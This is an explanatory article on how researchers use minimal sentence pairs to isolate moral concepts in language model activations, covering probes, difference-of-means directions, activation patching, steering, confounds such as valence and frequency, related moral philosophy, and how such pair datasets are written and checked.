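# Minimal contrastive pairs for isolating a moral or semantic concept in language model activations

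## What a minimal pair is and how it is used on model activations

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one word or short phrase, chosen to change one feature and keep the rest. Linguists have long used such pairs to work out which differences of sound or grammar matter in a language. Researchers who study the internals of language models have borrowed the method. They run both texts through a model, compare its activations (the numbers it computes while processing each text), and attribute the difference to the feature. When the feature is a moral one, such as whether an act is a betrayal, they hope to find where and how the model represents that concept.

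*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses the pair "She betrayed the woman" / "She greeted the woman". The two sentences differ only in the contrast word, "betrayed" or "greeted".

### One pair inside a model

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token. That list, a vector, is the activation (or hidden state) at that token and layer. OLMo-2 1B, the small open model from the research institute Ai2 that Reblitz-Richardson worked on, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation. If we count each word as one token for simplicity, each four-word sentence in the pair produces 64 vectors, or about 131,000 numbers.

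Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons then transform each token's vector in place. Information in models of this kind flows only from left to right, so the activations at "She" are identical in both runs. The activations at the contrast word differ from the input onward. The inputs at "the" and "woman" are the same again, so any difference there must have arrived through attention from the contrast word.

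The choice of token therefore matters. Reblitz-Richardson averages the activations over all tokens, which gives one vector per layer for each sentence. The average includes the activation at the contrast word, so part of the difference between the two averages is just the difference between the words "betrayed" and "greeted". The common alternative is to use only the last token. He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Probing*, do this for OpenAI's GPT-2 XL because every earlier word can influence the activation at the last one. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, do it because their prompts stop just before a verdict ("... is morally"), and the model predicts the next word from the activation at that point.

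The activation at the last token can still reflect the contrast word itself, because an attention head can carry the identity of "betrayed" forward to "woman" just as well as it can carry information about the sentence's meaning.

### Four things to do with a set of pairs

One pair is weak evidence, because a betrayal and a greeting have many differences besides the moral one. Researchers therefore collect dozens or hundreds of pairs and use them in one or more of four ways.

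The simplest is to train a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

A positive score counts as "moral", a negative one as "neutral". Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the scores match the labels, and the probe is then tested on pairs left out of training. Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe per layer on sentences from a set of 240 pairs. Averaged over the layers, the probes were correct about 96 per cent of the time on the test pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Such a result shows that the activations contain information that a weighted sum can use to separate the two classes, but not that the model itself uses that information.

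A probe's weights form a vector with as many entries as the activation, so they can also serve as a direction, meaning a vector in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. In a follow-up paper, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained separate probes for separate kinds of moral content, each with 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences. Many different sets of weights can separate so few examples, so a probe may be accurate while its direction is mostly noise. To check for this, Reblitz-Richardson retrained each probe on 200 random resamplings of the pairs and looked at whether the direction stayed roughly the same.

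A difference of means gets a direction without any training. The researcher averages the activations of all the moral versions, averages those of all the neutral versions, and subtracts:

*d* = mean(*h* of moral versions) − mean(*h* of neutral versions)

Differences that vary haphazardly from pair to pair tend to cancel, leaving the consistent ones, including any the researcher did not intend. A new text's score is the dot product of its activation and *d*, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. If new moral texts score higher than new neutral ones, the two classes are separated along *d*. As with a probe, this shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the classes, but not that the model uses it.

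Activation patching is different in kind, because it changes a run while the run is going on. Take two prompts from Liga and colleagues, "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and the same prompt with "Mocking". They score the model's answer by adding up the probabilities of 14 approving next words (acceptable, justified, right and so on) and subtracting the probabilities of 14 disapproving ones. Then:

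- They run the "Comforting" prompt and store the output of every attention head.
- They run the "Mocking" prompt, but replace the output of one head with the stored output of the same head. The rest of the model carries on from there.
- The change in the score is that head's effect on the pair. They put the head back and go on to the next.

Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 512 heads, so each pair takes 512 patched runs. The two versions need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. The model must also prefer one version to begin with, because otherwise there is no preference for a head to carry. Liga and colleagues therefore leave out any pair whose two scores differ by less than 0.02. If patching a head shifts the answer, something in that head's output affects the verdict on this pair, which is a causal result that a probe can't give. That something could be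 a judgment of the act or little more than which verb came first.

Steering also intervenes, but with a direction in place of a copied output. The researcher adds some multiple of the direction to the activations during a run,

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

and looks at what the model then writes or how it answers. If a direction from the crying-child sort of pair makes verdicts more approving, then the later layers respond to that direction in the expected way. That is evidence that the direction *can* change the output. Whether the model relies on it in ordinary operation is a separate matter, and the more direct test is to remove the direction from the activations and see what gets worse. A large enough α will disturb almost any output, so a convincing steering result also has to be specific: the verdict should move while the text stays coherent and other answers stay put.

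### Moral against neutral, better against worse

The two example pairs so far are of different kinds. "She betrayed the woman" / "She greeted the woman" is a moral-neutral pair, in which one version has moral content and the other has none. "Comforting a crying child" / "Mocking a crying child" is a better-worse pair, in which both acts have moral content and people judge one to be better than the other.

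A component that responds to any moral subject matter, kind or cruel, would respond to the betrayal but not to the greeting, so a set of moral-neutral pairs would identify it. It would respond equally to both versions of the crying-child pair, so subtracting their activations would cancel it out. The crying-child pair would instead identify a component that tracks approval and disapproval. Whether moral-neutral pairs also identify that component depends on which moral sentences the researcher chose. If most of them describe wrongdoing, as "betrayed" does, the set also contrasts bad with neutral, and the approval component will be mislabeled as moral content.

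A moral-neutral pair can at most isolate *whether* morality is involved, and a better-worse pair can at most isolate *which way* the judgment goes. Either pair may fail to do so, because other things may change along with the contrast word. A better-worse pair also need not involve morality. For example, forgetting to inspect a tent before a camping trip is worse than inspecting it, but the fault is one of prudence.

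Reblitz-Richardson's work contains both moral-neutral and better-worse pairs. The betrayal pair is moral-neutral, and Reblitz-Richardson calls detecting moral content alone "a low bar". Another set of 200 pairs keeps the main verb constant and makes a milder change. One better-worse pair in this set replaces "protect" with "humiliate" in "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today", and a reader has to consider the lie together with its motive to judge it.

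Researchers use the word "moral" for both contrasts. Liga and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies that label parts of a model as moral. In most of them, a component was labeled moral because it differed between moral inputs and either immoral or neutral ones, or because altering it changed a moral answer. These are different findings, so a report of a "moral neuron" or "moral direction" means little unless the reader knows which contrast produced it.

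### Where the method comes from

According to the *Grammatical Features Inventory*, an anonymous Icelander of the mid-12th century used minimal pairs of words to argue for a spelling reform that would suit the sounds of Icelandic. In the mid-20th century, phonologists made minimal pairs a standard tool for discovering the phonemes (the distinctive sounds) of an unfamiliar language. English "let" and "lit" differ only in their vowel and mean different things, so the two vowels must be separate phonemes. *The Commutation Test and Minimal Pairs* advises repeating the test across several series of words, in different phonetic surroundings, until further series add nothing new, rather than relying on a single pair.

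The method spread from sounds to grammar, and then to language models. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, published 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs such as "The cats annoy Tim" / "The cats annoys Tim". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In a sample of the pairs, the majority vote of human raters matched the intended answer 96.4 per cent of the time. A program generated the sentences by placing different words into templates, which are fixed sentence patterns. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety of structure. Warstadt and colleagues had acknowledged that some sentences were implausible, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argued that the comparison is still valid because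 both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* why such a comparison can be sound. They argue that a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to want to convey its message and on whether the sentence conveys it grammatically. The effect of the message can easily outweigh that of grammar. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. In a proper minimal pair, both sentences have the same most likely message and one of them contains a single error, so the difference in probability reflects grammar. Hu and colleagues call this a theoretical ideal, which real pairs only approach.

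That ideal doesn't apply to moral pairs, because they are used to study a difference in message. "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" differ in whether a betrayal occurs, and also in whatever else comes with a betrayal.

Researchers then turned from sentence probabilities to the activations behind them. In one study, He and colleagues trained classifiers on the BLiMP pairs at every layer of GPT-2 XL. For comparison, they averaged the word vectors in each sentence using GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. On 26 of the 67 sets, classifiers using these averages scored above 0.9, where 1 is perfect, so a classifier hardly needed a language model for those sets. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, compared activation differences for 150,000 pairs across more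 than 100 models. The differences were similar within narrow grammatical categories but much less so within broad ones. Researchers also moved from grammar to meaning in these years. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) uses a set of grammatical pairs and a set of conceptual pairs for each language it covers.

Treating a difference as a *direction* also comes from work on word embeddings such as GloVe, which store one vector per word. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took ten gendered word pairs, such as she/he, daughter/son and mother/father, and subtracted one vector from the other in each. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variance, and they used it to measure and reduce gender stereotypes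 in the embedding. They noted that the ten differences are not parallel in practice, because each pair has its own associations, some words have a second meaning (one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it), and word counts in any finite body of text are noisy.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, extended this approach to morality and reported a "moral direction" in Google's model BERT. They didn't use pairs, because they found it difficult to define pairs of normative and non-normative actions. Instead, they chose sets of positive, neutral and negative verbs, put each verb into several question templates ("Should I lie?"), averaged the results and looked for the direction of greatest variation. This direction accounted for only about a quarter of the variance, but scores along it correlated well with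 people's answers about what one should and shouldn't do.

Small edits to moral scenarios came from a different line of work, which tests models on their answers. The ETHICS benchmark, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, has more than 130,000 examples, many of them in contrasting versions. In one example, Eric sees a man running towards the elevator and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button to close it. The edits are often longer than a word or two, so these pairs are looser than minimal pairs, but they serve a similar purpose, which is to stop a model from succeeding on superficial cues.

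Several builders of moral datasets take their topics from Moral Foundations Theory. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham proposed in this theory that morality has several distinct bases: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion, sanctity/degradation and liberty/oppression, which was added later. Reblitz-Richardson drew 40 pairs from each of the six to cover them evenly, without claiming that a model divides morality this way.

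Since 2025, researchers have used pairs and similar contrasts to label neurons, attention heads, directions and sparse autoencoder features (learned vectors whose weighted sum approximates an activation) as moral. The basic procedure is now routine enough to automate. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, built an AI agent that needs only the name of a concept. For gender, it writes 25 pairs like "The doctor said she would call back" / "The doctor said he would call back", collects the activation at the contrast word and takes the difference of means as the direction. The agent is instructed to vary the sentence structure and the professions so that the direction does not depend on one pattern.

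They tested the agent on ten concepts, such as references to JSON objects in programming, using Google's Gemma 2 9B. The agent's directions separated texts that express a concept from texts that don't with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.86 when the texts without the concept were on closely related topics. Features from a sparse autoencoder, which takes far more computation to train, scored 0.70 and 0.69 on the same two tests.

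Under the agent's instructions, the two sentences should be identical except for the word that bears the concept, "so that the activation difference isolates the concept". This assumption is reasonable for "she" and "he", which differ in little besides gender, but "betrayed" and "greeted" also differ in how pleasant they are, how common they are and what sort of story they usually belong to.

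## What subtracting one activation from the other can show in theory

Subtracting the activation for "She greeted the woman" from the activation for "She betrayed the woman" returns every difference between the two at once. But these differences don't all behave alike when a researcher averages over many pairs. For pair number *i*, we can write the result of the subtraction as a sum of three vectors:

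*d*ᵢ = *m* + *b* + *e*ᵢ

Here *m* is the moral feature, and *b* is whatever else changes in the same way in every pair. If the moral version always contains a less pleasant, rarer and more intense word, then *b* includes valence (how pleasant a word is), word frequency and intensity. The term *e*ᵢ is the effect of the particular words swapped in pair *i*. Swapping "greeted" for "betrayed" changes the activations differently from swapping "thanked" for "robbed".

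The average over *n* pairs is then

*m* + *b* + (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ)/*n*

Averaging the differences over *n* pairs partly cancels the word traces, because they point in different directions. The other two parts stay at full size because they are the same in every pair.

A different analysis of the same pairs can't remove *b* either. Adding any vector *x* to *m* and subtracting it from *b* leaves every *d*ᵢ unchanged, so the pairs determine only the sum *m* + *b*. To separate the two, a researcher needs other information, such as a second set of pairs that contains *b* without *m*. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes the same ambiguity in individual pairs of words, where one pair can correspond to several concepts and the intended one is hard to isolate.

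### A worked example

Suppose the three parts are at right angles to one another, with lengths 1 for *m*, 0.8 for *b* and 4 for each *e*ᵢ, and that the word traces of different pairs are also at right angles to each other. These lengths are invented for illustration. Each *e*ᵢ is the longest part because two verbs differ in far more ways than the one under study.

The sum of *n* vectors of length 4, all at right angles to each other, has length 4√*n*, so their average has length 4/√*n*. By Pythagoras, the average difference has length √(1² + 0.8² + 4²/*n*). The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the average difference and *m*, it is 1/√(1² + 0.8² + 4²/*n*).

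| Illustrative set of pairs | Length of the remaining word trace | Cosine with *m* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word pair repeated in 40 templates | 4.00 | 0.24 |
| 10 word pairs in 4 templates each | 1.26 | 0.56 |
| 40 independent word pairs | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 240 independent word pairs | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Unlimited independent word pairs | 0 | 0.78 |

The first three sets each contain 40 sentence pairs and differ only in how many distinct word pairs the researcher used. That number matters because repeating a word pair in a new template also repeats its word trace. The example generously assumes that templates add nothing of their own.

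Using more than 40 word pairs helps little. Going from 40 pairs to 240 raises the cosine from 0.70 to 0.77, and no number of pairs raises it above 0.78, which still leaves the direction 39 degrees from *m*. Matching the words for pleasantness and frequency helps more. If this halves *b* to 0.4, 40 pairs give a cosine of 0.80.

Even with a cosine of 0.78, the error is systematic. Suppose *b* is entirely valence, and a researcher scores new texts by their dot product with *m* + *b*. A text with the moral feature and no unpleasantness would score 1. An earthquake report with no moral content, but twice as unpleasant as the typical moral sentence in the set, would score 2 × 0.8² = 1.28, so the "moral direction" would rank it above the moral text.

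*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measures how far a shared difference can shift a direction, though with topics rather than minimal pairs. It derives directions for ten concepts from two training sets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90 per cent of its examples from a single cluster of topics. With the skewed set, a direction from a simple averaging method had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's direction, and its score on a steering benchmark fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction, which requires topic labels, raised the score to 0.583. A method that filtered out the unwanted variation using only the concept labels scored 0.543, and its direction had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic's. A *b* can therefore be removed, but both methods used more information than a simple average does.

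### Concepts as directions

Writing *m* without a subscript assumes that the moral feature adds the same vector in every pair. This is a case of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify a method.

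*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) formally defines linear representation using counterfactual word pairs, such as "king"/"queen" and "man"/"woman", which differ only in the value of one concept. A language model stores a vector for each word it can produce and uses it to compute how likely that word is to come next. A concept has a linear representation among these vectors if subtracting one word's vector from the other's gives the same direction for every pair, though the lengths may differ. For example, "queen" minus "king" must point in the same direction as "woman" minus "man".

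They also define the concept's direction among the vectors for *contexts*, which are closer to the activations that researchers compare in moral pairs. They use pairs such as "He is the monarch of England, " and "She is the monarch of England, ". The second context must make the target concept more likely without affecting any concept that can vary independently of it. In the notation above, this means that *b* must contain no such concept. They prove that adding the direction from such pairs to a context raises the probability of the target concept and leaves the independent ones unchanged. But they acknowledge that such pairs are hard to find, and in their own experiments they computed the context directions from word pairs instead.

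Their experiments covered 27 concepts in Meta's Llama-2 7B. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the words in its pairs, then checked whether each pair lined up with the average of the other pairs better than randomly chosen word pairs did. Every concept passed except the relation between a thing and its parts.

None of the 27 concepts is moral, but one is word frequency, which Park and colleagues measured with common and uncommon synonyms such as "bad" and "terrible". Frequency therefore appears to have its own direction, at least among the word vectors, and is a realistic candidate for *b*. The example also shows how hard it is to build a clean pair, since "terrible" is both rarer and more severe than "bad".

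These results may not apply directly to moral pairs. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory covers only a model's last layer, whereas studies of moral pairs usually look at the intermediate layers too. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in those intermediate layers, but nobody has a settled explanation for this. Also, not every concept is a direction; some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle.

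The same survey describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on the model's activations classified discs as black or white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers relabeled the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose disc was on each square rather than its color. By analogy, a set of pairs labeled "betrayal" could give a poor direction because the model classifies the same acts differently, perhaps by who gets hurt or by whether people usually disapprove.

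Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. A testable claim has to name one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset, and specify whether the feature can be read from the activations or whether the model uses it.

The right angles in the worked example also depend on how angles are measured. Park and colleagues show that training does not determine the angles between concepts. Stretching or skewing the space of word vectors, and making the opposite change to the context vectors, changes the angles but leaves every probability the model outputs the same. They therefore propose a different way of measuring angles, under which concepts that vary independently are at right angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count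 as the same. A different measure would change the cosines in the table, but *b* would still survive, because its survival follows from addition alone.

If the moral feature's effect depends on context, *m* also needs a subscript, and the average is taken over whichever contexts the researcher included. Suppose betraying a friend shifts the activations in one direction and betraying a criminal gang shifts them in a direction at right angles to it. A set with equal numbers of each gives a direction halfway between, with a cosine of about 0.71 with each. If the two shifts were opposite, the average would be zero even though the model represents betrayal in every sentence that describes it, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has no such representation.

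### Tests for accepting or rejecting a direction

Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes a set of checks on whether a few directions can stand for a concept at all. The paper is meant for social scientists, who might want to know how a respectful tone in a campaign's text messages affects voters when the policy content stays the same. Sood's method collects the activation differences from a set of minimal pairs and applies principal component analysis to find the few directions (typically one to ten) that account for most of them. It assumes, as the averaging argument does, that the concept is the main systematic change and that incidental changes average out. The checks are as follows:

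- Do a few directions account for most of the variation among the differences, or is much of each difference left over?
- Do two random halves of the pairs give the same directions? Do different templates or subject areas?
- Does movement along the main direction match people's ratings of how much the concept changed, and can a simple classifier use it to tell which version of a pair has more of the concept?
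- Does movement along the main direction also follow changes in length, sentiment, topic or how predictable the text is? Do pairs built for another concept give nearly the same direction?

The answers lead to one of three verdicts. If the verdict is "clean subspace", the researcher can interpret the results as effects of the concept as that model represents it. If it is "noisy", the results are exploratory. If it is "no subspace", the researcher should not claim to have isolated the concept. The third verdict is the most useful part of the proposal, because averaging always returns some direction, even if that direction doesn't correspond to a concept. Sood gives no numerical cut-offs and reports no experiments, so we don't yet know how well the checks work.

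In the worked example with 40 independent word pairs, the first direction accounts for only 12 per cent of the total variation, and directions from two random halves have a cosine of 0.67. When one word pair is repeated in 40 templates, all the differences are identical, so the first direction accounts for 100 per cent and the two halves give the same direction. The repeated pair would therefore do better on the first two checks, even though its direction has a cosine of only 0.24 with the moral feature, compared with 0.70 for the varied set. Stability is evidence of a consistent difference between the two versions, but that difference may come only from repeating the same two verbs. A fair test of stability has to hold out whole word pairs, not just sentences.

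The check for unwanted features has a similar gap. Sood recommends looking for a correlation, across pairs, between movement along the direction and changes in properties such as sentiment. If the moral version is more unpleasant by the same amount in every pair, the change in sentiment doesn't vary, so there is no correlation to find. A researcher can detect a constant *b* more directly by testing whether the average change in sentiment is zero. The comparison with pairs built for another concept would also work. In the example, the direction from unlimited moral pairs has a cosine of 0.62 with *b*, so non-moral pairs that vary only in valence would reveal the overlap. Sood does warn that side effects shared across pairs can mix the concept with others.

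Some experimental evidence suggests that agreement between pairs matters. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 datasets about a chat model's behavior and personality. Steering worked more reliably for behaviors where the activation differences between training pairs pointed in similar directions, and for those where positive and negative examples were better separated along the resulting direction. Braun interprets this to mean that steering becomes unreliable when a single line poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior.

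Successful steering still doesn't show whether *m* or *b* caused the effect. Adding *m* + *b* to a run adds both, and either may change the verdict. More generally, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some changes to an activation have, to a first approximation, no effect on the output, so adding such a change to a steering direction gives a different direction with the same results. Braun also found experimentally that directions derived for the same behavior from seven kinds of prompt were distinct but performed about equally well.

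### Whether one moral feature can change alone

The difficulty so far has been finding words that change only the moral feature. Moral philosophers were working on a version of this problem long before language models existed, and some doubt that the method would give a general answer even with perfect pairs.

The best-known pair comes from Rachels's *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones, who has the same motive and plan, walks in and sees his cousin slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. He stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under, and watches him drown. Rachels insists that the cases be alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die, because otherwise we couldn't know which difference was responsible for a difference in our judgments. He finds Jones no less reprehensible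 than Smith, and concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in itself. If so, a doctor who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who lets the patient die for the same reasons.

Rachels also attributes the common belief that killing is worse than letting die to the cases people hear about. Most of the killings are murders, while most of the cases of letting die involve doctors with humane motives, so people, he argues, blame the act for what is the fault of the motive. This is the problem of *b* in another setting. Rachels was writing about people, but a language model could plausibly learn the same association from its training text. A pair that swaps "killed" for "let die" might then change the model's representation of the motive even if neither sentence mentions one.

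Even this pair may not be minimal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Scott Hill objects that Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, whereas Smith did not have the option of letting him die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him. Hill judges this man worse than both Smith and Jones, and takes that as evidence that killing is worse than letting die.

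*The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) raises a deeper objection, which applies even if the two cases are perfectly matched. Rachels argues that because a factor makes no difference in one pair of cases, it makes no difference in itself. This assumes that a factor that matters anywhere must matter in every matched pair. Kagan traces the assumption to the view that each factor contributes a fixed amount to an act's moral status, which is the sum of these contributions. But factors might multiply, or combine in some other way, and then a factor could matter a great deal in one setting and not at all in another.

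*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* supports the objection with a pair that gives the opposite result. In the first version, you are driving two injured people to hospital when you see a boulder rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside. If you stop to save him, the other two will die, and it is permissible to drive on. In the second version, the boulder is blocking the road, and you can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it onto Charlie, which is not permissible. The only apparent difference is again between doing harm and allowing it, but in this pair it changes what is permissible.

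Warren Quinn's account, which both of these overviews describe, shows how the two results can fit together. Quinn holds that causing harm requires a stronger justification than allowing it, but that without a justification the two can be equally bad. Suppose allowing a death requires 1 unit of justification and causing one requires 10. Saving two lives provides 5, which is enough to justify driving on but not pushing the boulder. The hope of an inheritance provides none, so Smith and Jones both lack justification, and the difference between 1 and 10 doesn't affect the result. Richard Trammell adds that our intuitions may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference in the bath cases, just as we can't taste the difference between two distinct wines once they are mixed with the juice of green persimmons.

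### The case for contrasts, and what it means for averaging

The encyclopedia's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* list papers by Malm (1992) and Purves (2011) that defend contrast cases against these criticisms. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that the problem is a naive form of addition, not addition itself. His example is a view that he attributes to Kant, that it is better for a virtuous person to be happy but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. This view would be impossible if happiness and virtue each had a fixed value and we simply added the two. But unlike a bicycle's pedal and frame, happiness and virtue are not separate parts of a situation, so adding their values counts what they share twice. Brown shows that with a definition that avoids double counting, the values do add up and the view is consistent. This supports addition but not Rachels's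 conclusion, because the difference happiness makes still depends on whose it is.

A more modest defense is that contrasts are still good evidence when they reveal a difference. If two cases are alike except for one factor and we judge them differently, then the factor matters at least in that setting. Finding no difference doesn't show that the factor is irrelevant elsewhere. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* objects that even a difference in judgment only shows what people intuitively *treat* as morally significant, which may not be what is significant.

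None of these philosophers discusses activations, so what follows is an inference from their arguments. That last objection is much weaker when the subject is a language model, because the aim is to find out what the model treats as significant. Kagan's objection still applies. If moral factors add up, and the model represents them that way, then pooling pairs from many settings is right, and the average approaches *m* + *b*. If they interact, the average depends on the mix of settings. With the illustrative lengths of 1 for *m* and 0.8 for *b*, if the moral feature makes a difference in only half of the pairs, the average moral part shrinks to 0.5 with unlimited pairs while *b* stays at 0.8, and the cosine with *m* falls from 0.78 to 0.53. Adding pairs won't fix this, so the researcher has to sort them by setting and compare the directions before pooling, which is one of the checks Sood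 recommends.

Brown's example gives the extreme case. It pairs "The kind man was happy" with "The kind man was unhappy", and "The cruel man was happy" with "The cruel man was unhappy", then subtracts the second activation from the first in each pair. If a model represents what people deserve, in line with Kant's view, the moral part of the difference points one way for the kind man and the opposite way for the cruel man. Over equal numbers of kind and cruel people, that part averages to zero. The only consistent difference left is that happiness is more pleasant than unhappiness, so the resulting "moral direction" would be a direction for valence.

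The same four sentences also suggest a way to remove *b*. Instead of averaging the two differences, subtract one from the other:

(*m* + *b* + *e*) − (−*m* + *b* + *e*) = 2*m*

The contrast words are the same in both pairs, so their valence, frequency and word trace cancel, leaving only the part that changes sign. This works only if "happy" and "unhappy" make the same non-moral contribution after "kind" as after "cruel", which assumes that the factors combine additively. The result could also come from consistency of tone. In the two outcomes that are better on Kant's view, a pleasant word follows a pleasant word or an unpleasant word follows an unpleasant one, so a model that encoded only whether a sentence's tone was consistent would produce the same pattern without representing what anyone deserves.

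## How moral pair datasets are written and checked by people

The size of *b*, the unwanted difference that repeats in every pair, depends on who writes the pairs and what they check. Each method prevents some faults but not others. Reblitz-Richardson had a language model write 1,200 pairs and wrote another 200 by hand. Liga and colleagues wrote 282 pairs, and five people who did not know the expected results rated most of them.

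### Pairs that a language model writes and judges

The betrayal pair belongs to a pool of 1,200 moral-neutral pairs, 200 for each of the six moral foundations. Reblitz-Richardson built the pool in stages, which the follow-up paper on moral foundations summarizes:

- A person writes example pairs, called seeds, and audits their quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, generates many more pairs from the seeds. The neutral sentence should keep the structure and topic of the moral one and lose only its moral content.
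- Automatic gates discard a pair if one sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, if the two are too far apart on a numerical measure of similarity, if the neutral sentence contains a word from a list of moral keywords, or if the pair duplicates another.
- A language model judges whether the remaining sentences sound natural and whether the neutral ones really are neutral.

A program then draws 40 pairs per foundation at random, with a fixed seed so that anyone can repeat the draw. The experiments use the resulting 240 pairs, 192 to train the probes and 48 to test them.

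The gates are easy to run and repeat, but they mostly check form. The length gate accepts a six-word sentence beside a nine-word one. The keyword gate would catch the word "unfair" in a neutral sentence, but not an unfair act described in plain words. Only the model judge checks for such acts, and it may well miss the same moral overtones that the model that wrote the sentence missed.

Reblitz-Richardson describes the 240 pairs as swaps of a single token in an otherwise constant sentence. "She betrayed the woman" / "She greeted the woman" fits that description. But Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Output Dilution*, a companion paper that uses the same data, prints three pairs from the pool that don't:

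- Care: someone offers shelter to a person stranded in a storm. In the neutral version, the offer is of directions, to a person lost in a new city.
- Fairness: a manager promotes the best-qualified candidate in spite of personal ties. In the neutral version, the promotion goes to whoever applied first.
- Loyalty: "She reported her company's illegal dumping to protect the community" becomes, in the neutral version, "She reported her company's quarterly earnings to the board".

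The two versions in each pair share roughly a third to a half of their words, not counting function words such as "the" and "to". The 240 pairs were drawn at random from the pool, so they probably include many like these. Such pairs are matched sentences more than minimal pairs, so the difference in activations between the two versions reflects the contrast between a storm and a city, or between dumping and earnings, as well as any moral difference.

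The neutral versions are also questionable. Giving directions to a lost stranger is kind, so the care pair contrasts a larger kindness with a smaller one. Many people would say that promoting whoever applied first is unfair to better candidates. In the loyalty pair, the category is doubtful, because a woman who reports her employer's crimes is loyal to the community at the expense of the company.

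All three moral sentences describe conduct that most people would praise, whereas "She betrayed the woman" describes a wrong. Mixing good and bad acts keeps the set from contrasting bad with neutral, but only if the two are reasonably balanced. They also need to be balanced within each foundation, since a set that is balanced overall can still have mostly good deeds in one foundation and mostly bad ones in another.

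### Neutral sentences with moral content

Reblitz-Richardson followed OLMo-2 1B through its training to see when a probe could first detect each moral foundation. In an early version of the data, some of the neutral sentences carried moral content, which made one foundation look unstable. With the later pairs, all six foundations stabilize by training step 3,000. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that findings are artifacts if they depend on particular pairs rather than on the property under study.

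A few bad sentences can produce such an effect. In the later set, each foundation has eight test pairs, or 16 sentences, so one mislabeled sentence can change the measured accuracy by 6 percentage points.

Moral content in the neutral sentences also makes the directions for different foundations look more alike than they are, as Reblitz-Richardson notes in the follow-up paper. Even perfectly neutral sentences can have this effect if the same ones are used for several concepts. The paper demonstrates this with six non-moral concepts, including tense, sentiment and grammatical number. When every sentence had its own matched neutral partner, the six directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.013. The average rose to 0.53 when all six concepts were contrasted with the same 40 neutral sentences, because every direction then included whatever was peculiar to those sentences.

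An early release of the software behind these studies, Reblitz-Richardson's *DeepSteer* (2026), matched sentences much more loosely. It took about 300 moral sentences and paired each with one of 300 neutral sentences about cooking, weather, sports, gardening and so on. By default, it matched them by the number of words, so a sentence about betrayal could end up next to one about tomatoes. (It could also have a language model write the neutral sentences, which the documentation recommends as the better option.)

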